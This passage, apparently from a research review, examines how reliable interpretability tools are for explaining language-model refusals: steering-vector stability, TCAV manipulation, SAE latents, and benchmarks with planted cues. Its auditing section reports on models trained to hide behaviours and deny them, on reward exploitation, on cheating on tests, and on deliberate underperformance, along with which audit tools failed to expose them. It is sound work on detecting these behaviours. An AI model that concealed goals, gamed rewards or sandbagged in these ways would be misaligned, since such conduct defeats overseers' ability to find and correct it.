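where $\mu$ is the true difference in means and $T$ is the total variance within each group. Suppose $\mu$ has length 2 and $T$ is 100, which is spread over thousands of coordinates. The similarity is then 0.39 with 32 prompts per group, 0.72 with 128 and 0.91 with 500. Joad and colleagues' separate estimates of a vector for refusals of harmless prompts had a similarity of 0.77. If their samples were independent, noise made up about 23% of each estimate's squared length.

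Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this kind of variation for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs. Most behaviours passed a similarity of 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are usually enough. But each subset shares its pairs with the reference, which raises the similarity. By the same arithmetic as above, 0.95 with the reference corresponds to only about 0.86 between two separate sets of 150 pairs. A refusal vector might need more prompts, because unmatched prompts add variance, or fewer, because harmful and harmless prompts may differ more than the two answers in each of Braun's pairs.

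The choice of comparison examples also matters. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) reports that TCAV results vary significantly with the random seed used to pick the non-concept examples. Changing the comparison set can even reverse the conclusion, however many examples each set contains. Suppose the concept examples have a mean activation of (3, 2) and the class score has the gradient (1, −1). If the comparison set is centred on (1, 1), the concept vector is (2, 1) and the sensitivity is +1, so the concept seems to favour the class. If the set is centred on (2, 0), the vector is (1, 2) and the sensitivity is −1, so the concept seems to count against the class.

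Schnoor and colleagues also manipulated a concept vector directly in activation space to raise or lower the TCAV scores of selected classes, which they present as a worst case. Someone who can choose the vector can obtain a wide range of scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much an honest change of comparison set would affect them.

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* shows that manipulating the concept examples can change TCAV's explanations. The researchers changed each pixel in pictures of corgis by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, moving the pictures' activations towards the average for honeycomb textures. This increased TCAV's rating of how important "corgi" was for the class "honeycomb". In another experiment, altered pictures of stripes made "striped" appear unimportant for "zebra", even in two networks that the researchers hadn't used to design the changes.

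The researchers repeated their main tests with 70 sets of random comparison images, and the manipulation still worked. Repeating TCAV with new random images therefore guards against an unlucky comparison set but not against tampered concept examples, because every repetition uses the same concept examples. Rebuilding the vector from an independent collection of concept examples would be a better check. The same check would help with refusal vectors, many of which come from a few public datasets, although a reader can spot a strange prompt more easily than an altered pixel.

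### Sparse autoencoders: new seeds and new wording

SAE training starts from random weights, so a different random seed may lead to different latents. Barez and colleagues include this instability in their list of SAE failure modes. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs can reconstruct artificial data from mostly wrong directions, which suggests a possible cause. If many sets of directions reconstruct the data about equally well, the starting weights may determine which set the training finds.

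To check a latent that seems to explain refusals, a researcher could train a second SAE with another seed and look for the latent with the most similar direction. Some similarity is expected by chance, because the search picks the best of many candidates. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.08, so a cosine of 0.9 would be good evidence that both runs found the same feature. If no latent is similar, the first one may be an artifact of its training run, and the researcher should at least check whether a group of latents in the second SAE explains the same refusals.

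Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents survive a change of wording. They studied TopK SAEs, which allow at most $k$ latents to be active at a time. The sensitivity of latent $i$ is the chance that it stays active on a paraphrase $x'$ of a text $x$ on which it was active:

$$S_i = P\big(i \text{ active on } x' \mid i \text{ active on } x\big)$$

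In GPT-2, latents that were active at least half of the time had an average sensitivity of at least 0.956 in the SAEs compared. Rare latents, active 0.5–5% of the time, averaged 0.650 in a small SAE and 0.585 in one with four times as many latents and a larger $k$. Most of this decline came from the larger $k$. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, averaged over three SAE sizes, but improved reconstruction. Of the active latents nearest the top-$k$ cutoff, 94.1% dropped out of the top $k$ after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from the cutoff. An extra training objective that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points.

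Concepts that trigger refusals are probably rare in ordinary text, so this problem could well affect them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss is legitimate, because a latent for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word. Average sensitivity varied little between training seeds, with a standard error of about 0.015 in the small SAE. But two SAEs can have the same average sensitivity without sharing any latents.

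### Steering that fails on individual prompts

A stable vector can still have inconsistent effects across prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built difference-in-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's traits and attitudes, and tested them in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each prompt, they steered the model at seven strengths and measured how fast the intended answer's score rose relative to the other answer's as the strength increased. In several datasets, the relative score fell on almost half of the prompts, the opposite of the intended effect.

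Part of the variation between prompts was unrelated to the trait. Some vectors worked much better for one answer letter or word than for the other, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the examples so that the intended answer was equally often A and B and, where relevant, "Yes" and "No". In some datasets, this difference explained much of the variation. A refusal vector could similarly work better on questions than on commands, even if its training examples included both equally often.

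*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in Llama 2 on 36 datasets. The vectors moved about a third of all prompts the wrong way, from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. The 50% is hard to interpret, because a vector with tiny, haphazard effects would also produce it. But Tan and colleagues found some datasets in which the prompts formed two clusters, one with a negative effect, which is better evidence that the same vector has opposite effects on different prompts.

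Braun and colleagues found two warning signs in the training activations. Steering was less reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in many directions, so that their average described few of the pairs well. It was also less reliable when the two groups overlapped along the vector. They measured the separation as

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the groups' average readings along the vector, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are the variances. In the first section's two-dimensional example, the averages are 3 and 1 and the variances are both 1, so $d'$ is 2. Both measures require only the activations used to build the vector, so refusal studies could easily report them.

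Seven formats of training prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples, produced vectors with similar average effects, even though the vectors' cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Low similarity alone therefore doesn't indicate that steering will fail, which fits the previous section's argument that different vectors can have the same effect.

### Results from one model may not hold in another

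Steering worked well on largely the same datasets in Tan and colleagues' two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found less consistency across models when it tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by contrasting the model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer. On one measure of TruthfulQA accuracy, it raised the score of the original Llama 7B from 0.26 to 0.32, left Llama 3 8B at 0.32, and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.44 to 0.39. The other two methods insert vectors that represent a task, such as translation, and their results also varied widely between models.

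These findings are compatible because a rank correlation compares the order of the datasets, not the size of the effects. They are only indirect evidence about refusal. DoLa doesn't use a concept vector, and Arditi and colleagues' refusal directions worked in all 13 models they tested. Still, someone who finds a refusal direction in one model should repeat the whole test in another before assuming it works there.

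### Why an average can hide reversals

None of these steering experiments counted written refusals. But refusal studies often report only the average change in the refusal rate, which can hide prompts on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. For example, a vector meant to reduce over-refusal could lower the number of refusals on 100 harmless prompts from 40 to 25 while making the model refuse some prompts it had previously answered.

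| | Answered after steering | Refused after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Refused before steering | 30 | 10 |
| Answered before steering | 45 | 15 |

The average improved by 15 points, but the model now refuses 15 prompts that it used to answer. If most of those are medical questions, the vector has made the model worse for people who ask about health. The average would be the same if 15 refusals had disappeared and nothing else had changed.

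Some reversals would occur without steering, because model outputs are usually partly random. If a model refuses a prompt half of the time, a second reply will reverse the first half of the time, equally often in each direction. Experimenters should draw several replies per prompt, or measure the probability of a refusal directly, and compare the number of reversals under steering with the number between two unsteered runs.

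### Stability tests that suit refusal

A stability test for refusal should record both the explanation and the model's behaviour. If replacing "kill" with "terminate" ends a refusal, an attribution that stayed the same would be wrong, because the cause of the refusal has gone. If a paraphrase leaves the refusal probability unchanged but the attribution moves to another word, either the method is unstable or the model has reached the same refusal in a different way. Replacing the highlighted words in both versions can distinguish these two cases. If the replacements have the same effects in both versions, the method is unstable. If the effects have moved with the attribution, the model's reasons for refusing have changed and the new attribution is correct.

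The table lists four things that researchers can vary.

| What to vary | What to compare | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful and harmless prompts used to build a vector | The vectors' similarity and their effects on each test prompt | Use samples that don't overlap, and include some from other datasets |
| The wording of the test prompts | Refusal probability, attributions and active latents | Check that each paraphrase is as harmful or harmless as the original |
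| The language | The effect of a vector built from English prompts and of one built from prompts in the other language | Measure refusal rates in each language first, and don't count refusals with a list of English phrases |
| The random seed | Latents from separately trained SAEs, or repeated replies to the same prompt | Compare matching latents with the best match among random directions |

How similar resampled vectors need to be depends on the claim. If refusal vectors from separate samples have a cosine of 0.8 with one another but only 0.1 with a vector for formality, they are stable enough to distinguish refusal from formality. Distinguishing between kinds of refusal is harder. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues' vectors for crime and hate speech had a cosine of 0.92, so claiming that they represent different things would require resampled crime vectors to have cosines above 0.92 with one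 another.

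## Tests in which the right answer is known

Most of the tests so far judge an explanation without knowing the correct one. An experimenter can avoid this problem by training a model to rely on a particular cue and then checking whether the explanation identifies it. Pahde and colleagues did this with synthetic birds. Such a test requires a model that actually relies on the planted cue. It also requires a cue that people couldn't have found just as easily without the explanation, which is harder to arrange.

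### Cues planted in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs. The classifier was also 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. A faithful attribution should therefore highlight the background.

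They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the right answer. One version gives all the importance to the background. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity of 0.44–0.70 to this version, and two relatives of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored below 0.08. The other version weights the background by the method's own map of the same background without the animal, and every method scored at least 0.78. That standard is lenient because it comes partly from the method under test. A method that only traced edges would outline the same bamboo both times and score well. Maps from a classifier trained on varied backgrounds would have been a useful control.

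Seeing the cue in a map didn't always lead people to reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for sale. With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients maps, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the model.

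In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then asked what happens when nobody knows which cue to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. To check that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whatever the cue or class.

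When the researchers knew the cue, attribution and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Attribution also highlighted cues in models that didn't rely on them. When the researchers treated the cue as unknown and compared explanations only on images without it, no method reliably distinguished the faulty models from normal ones. This last result isn't necessarily a failure of faithfulness, because an attribution can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray, so even a perfect method might give the same map for both models.

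In another study, 200 people used explanations to rate models, and the researchers warned only some of them about possible cues. No explanation helped unwarned participants detect the problem, while only TCAV helped those who were warned, and only for visible cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

The same difficulty applies to refusals. A developer who suspects that the word "kill" triggers refusals can compute attributions for prompts that contain it. But if a model refuses all questions about a certain town, no attribution will reveal this until someone happens to ask about the town.

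### Rules planted in a language model

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow hidden rules. Each model reads ten labelled facts and answers yes or no, for example on whether to buy a car or whether to violate a safety policy. The rule depends on one to four of the facts. In the policy case, these could be the level of oversight and whether logging is on. It trained some models to give the true reason for their answers, some to give a false reason and some to give none.

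An agent built from two language models then received ten of a model's answers and the output of one tool, and predicted that model's answers to 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage of answers the agent predicted correctly.

| Extra information | Models that give no reason | Models that give the true reason | Models that give a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
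| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

Only the gradient methods helped under all three conditions. The gains look small partly because the agent also had to work out exact thresholds. For models that gave no reason, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4. Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for a further 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, after allowing for which fact it was and its value. The figure was 19% for plain gradients and at most about 2% for SAE latents and the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely.

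This is stronger evidence for gradient attribution than the over-refusal studies, because the researchers knew the rule. But the inputs had ten separate, named facts, and ordinary requests don't divide so neatly.

The last row of the table shows why these tests need a questioning baseline. Let $D$ be the ten answers, $V$ the model's stated reason, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

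$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about $Y$ once the rest is known. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, the natural unit of information. If the model's stated reason already determines its answer, $I$ is zero and no tool can help, however faithful it is.

### Known effects of concepts

For concepts, researchers can also establish the right answer by editing texts. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had people rewrite short restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the visit: the food, the noise, the ambiance or the service. If $f$ is the output of a model that rates the reviews, the true effect of changing concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ is

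$$f(x_{c \to c'}) - f(x)$$

A concept method has to predict this effect. Suppose that changing the service from good to bad lowers the predicted chance of a positive rating from 0.80 to 0.50. If removing the "service" concept from the activations lowers it only to 0.70, the method gets the direction right but recovers only a third of the effect.

Methods differ in whether they correctly predict the direction or the size of an effect. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) took the directions found by two concept-removal methods, INLP and LEACE, and applied its own intervention to them. This improved the predicted direction of the effect but not its size for LEACE, and the reverse was true for INLP. An explanation's score can therefore depend on how the researcher changes the activations, even when the concept's directions stay the same.

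Removing a concept also differs from changing it. For example, a review with no information about the service is different from one with complaints about it. Directional ablation has the same problem. It sets the reading along a direction to zero, whereas rewriting a harmful request as a harmless one would presumably move the reading to about the average for harmless requests.

A version of CEBaB for refusals would need people to edit each request in three separate ways, changing its harmfulness, its topic or its phrasing. A vector labelled "harmfulness" should predict how much the first edit changes the refusal probability and predict almost no effect from the other two. This would test the vector's label as well as its influence on refusal.

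### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Other benchmarks compare SAEs with simpler methods, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites two results in which SAEs did worse. In AxBench (2025), which compares ways of steering models, SAEs did worse than both prompting and difference-in-means vectors. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers using a few SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even when data were scarce or some labels were wrong. The comparison with prompting is weak evidence about faithfulness, because an instruction to refuse can change a model's behaviour without explaining its other refusals. The comparison with difference-in-means vectors is more relevant, since both methods identify directions in the activations.

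Chanin's own study tests whether the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Two of the measures resemble specificity tests for refusal latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one concept and checks whether classifiers for related concepts still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which all doctors are male, then removes the latents for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

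Both tests did badly. When Chanin ran TPP five times on the same SAE, removing 50 latents each time, the average score was 0.094. The scores varied so much between runs that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions and added an ideal SAE that used the true directions. At SCR's usual setting of 10 latents, the ideal SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR scores had a −0.64 correlation with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions, so better SAEs tended to score lower.

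Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a concept, did better. Its scores had correlations of 0.48–0.87 with recovery for concepts involving directions the SAEs were large enough to learn. The most dependable version used 113 datasets instead of five, but was still poor at separating similar SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, and the main probing scores differed by only 0.03. On a similar measure, Chanin found that comparing one run of each SAE can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used three training runs, which helps, but the gap is still close to the noise. For the same reason, a study that identifies refusal latents by removing them should repeat the procedure with several seeds before concluding that one SAE isolates refusal better than another.

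### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

In some experiments, researchers hide a behaviour in a chat model and ask an auditor to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system, and three of four human teams found it. The teams could use SAEs and several other techniques, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much each tool contributed. They gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, by training half of the copies on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all of them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run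 succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Steering with an "honesty" vector | 22.3% |

For the tools in the second to fourth rows, another language model generated many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, so much of the gain came from trying more prompts.

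Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, raising success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, success stayed at about 34%. With stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any type of model.

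A failed audit doesn't prove that a tool gave false information. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent didn't work out what was wrong. An audit can also succeed without proving that the tool is faithful. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. It got the topic from the latents and confirmed the behaviour by asking questions.

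Of the 14 behaviours, the closest to refusal is withholding information when users might harm animals. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs. Unusual refusals are probably easy to notice once an auditor asks about the right topic, so finding them is a poor test of an explanation. A better test would be whether the tool identifies which part of a request triggered the refusal. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which chat access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

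### Why planted behaviours may be too easy to explain

A planted behaviour usually comes from brief, narrow training, which can leave obvious traces in the activations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models and adjusted the training so that versions of the same habit appeared about equally often.

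The tools' success still varied widely. SAEs gave little valid signal. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. That figure fell to 16.3% when the researchers planted the habits by training new models on the first models' replies, and to 10.8% when they mixed the examples into a normal stage of the model's training. The rankings of the training methods often changed with the habit or base model.

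More realistic models aren't always harder to interpret, though. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They also planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Activations revealed more about this bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge. For another bias, involving women and rheumatoid arthritis, activations revealed less in models with better general chat ability. These are correlations, and their differing signs make it hard to predict how a tool would perform on a model that nobody had tampered with.

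Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. They collected many such cases, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points.

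Activation oracles, SAEs and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language all failed to improve the predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. For edits that did have an effect, the causal link appeared in the ordinary-language descriptions in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tool had worked on planted behaviours because a planted secret shows up in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. A natural cause is usually already in the prompt, so seeing it in the activations adds little. The researchers didn't test steering or patching, because changing the model during the test would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

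Ordinary refusals probably share something with both kinds of behaviour. Developers train models to refuse, and a single direction can control most safety refusals, so the last step in producing a refusal may be about as simple as a planted habit. But the cause of a refusal is usually in the request, so if someone asks about weapons, a latent labelled "weapons" will be active whether or not it contributes to the refusal.

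### What a planted refusal could test

The withholding model in *AuditBench* and the safety-policy rule in *Pando* both resemble a planted refusal, but neither experiment tested a refusal vector. For a direct test, researchers could train a chat model to refuse any harmless request that both mentions a river and asks for a list. The training prompts should mention rivers in many ways, often by name, so that the model has to learn the concept rather than a single word. They should also include harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a process, that the model is trained to answer.

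The researcher would first check the rule by adding and removing each condition. Suppose the model refuses 95% of requests that meet both conditions and 2% of all others. The table shows what each kind of explanation should then return.

| Explanation | Correct result | Revealing error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Shapley values of about 0.465 each for the river and the request for a list, when both are present | A high score for "kill" in a request for a list of ways to kill weeds by a river |
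| Concept vector for rivers | Adding it causes refusals of requests for lists but not of other requests | It causes refusals of everything, or works no better than a vector for mountains |
| SAE latents | A latent active on many different rivers, whose removal ends the planted refusals | A latent that separates refused from answered prompts but has no effect when removed |
| Circuit | A path on which both signals are necessary for the refusal | A path that still produces the refusal without one of them |
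| The model's own reason | The river and the list | A claim that the request is dangerous |

The correct results are less certain for the middle rows than for attribution. Training determines when the model refuses, but not how it computes the decision. The model might have no separate direction for rivers at the layer under test, and then a method that finds none would be correct. A test that doesn't assume a particular internal design is to compare the effect of removing a concept from the activations with the effect of rewriting the prompt, as in CEBaB.

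This test would also help separate refusal from harmfulness, since the triggering requests are harmless. The researcher could compute the usual difference-in-means vector from harmful and harmless prompts before planting the rule, then measure activations along it on the river requests afterward. If these measurements rose along with refusals and ablating the direction ended the planted refusals, the direction would be involved in more than safety. Asking the model to judge whether the requests are harmful, with neutral answer options as proposed in the section on specificity, could show whether it had instead learned to classify rivers as dangerous.

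The result may depend on how the rule was planted, so the researcher should repeat the test on models trained in several ways, with refusal rates matched. One model should be trained on the river examples mixed into ordinary safety training, and another on the replies of a model that already follows the rule. If a method finds the river only in the narrowly trained model, researchers have little reason to trust it on refusals that come from ordinary training.
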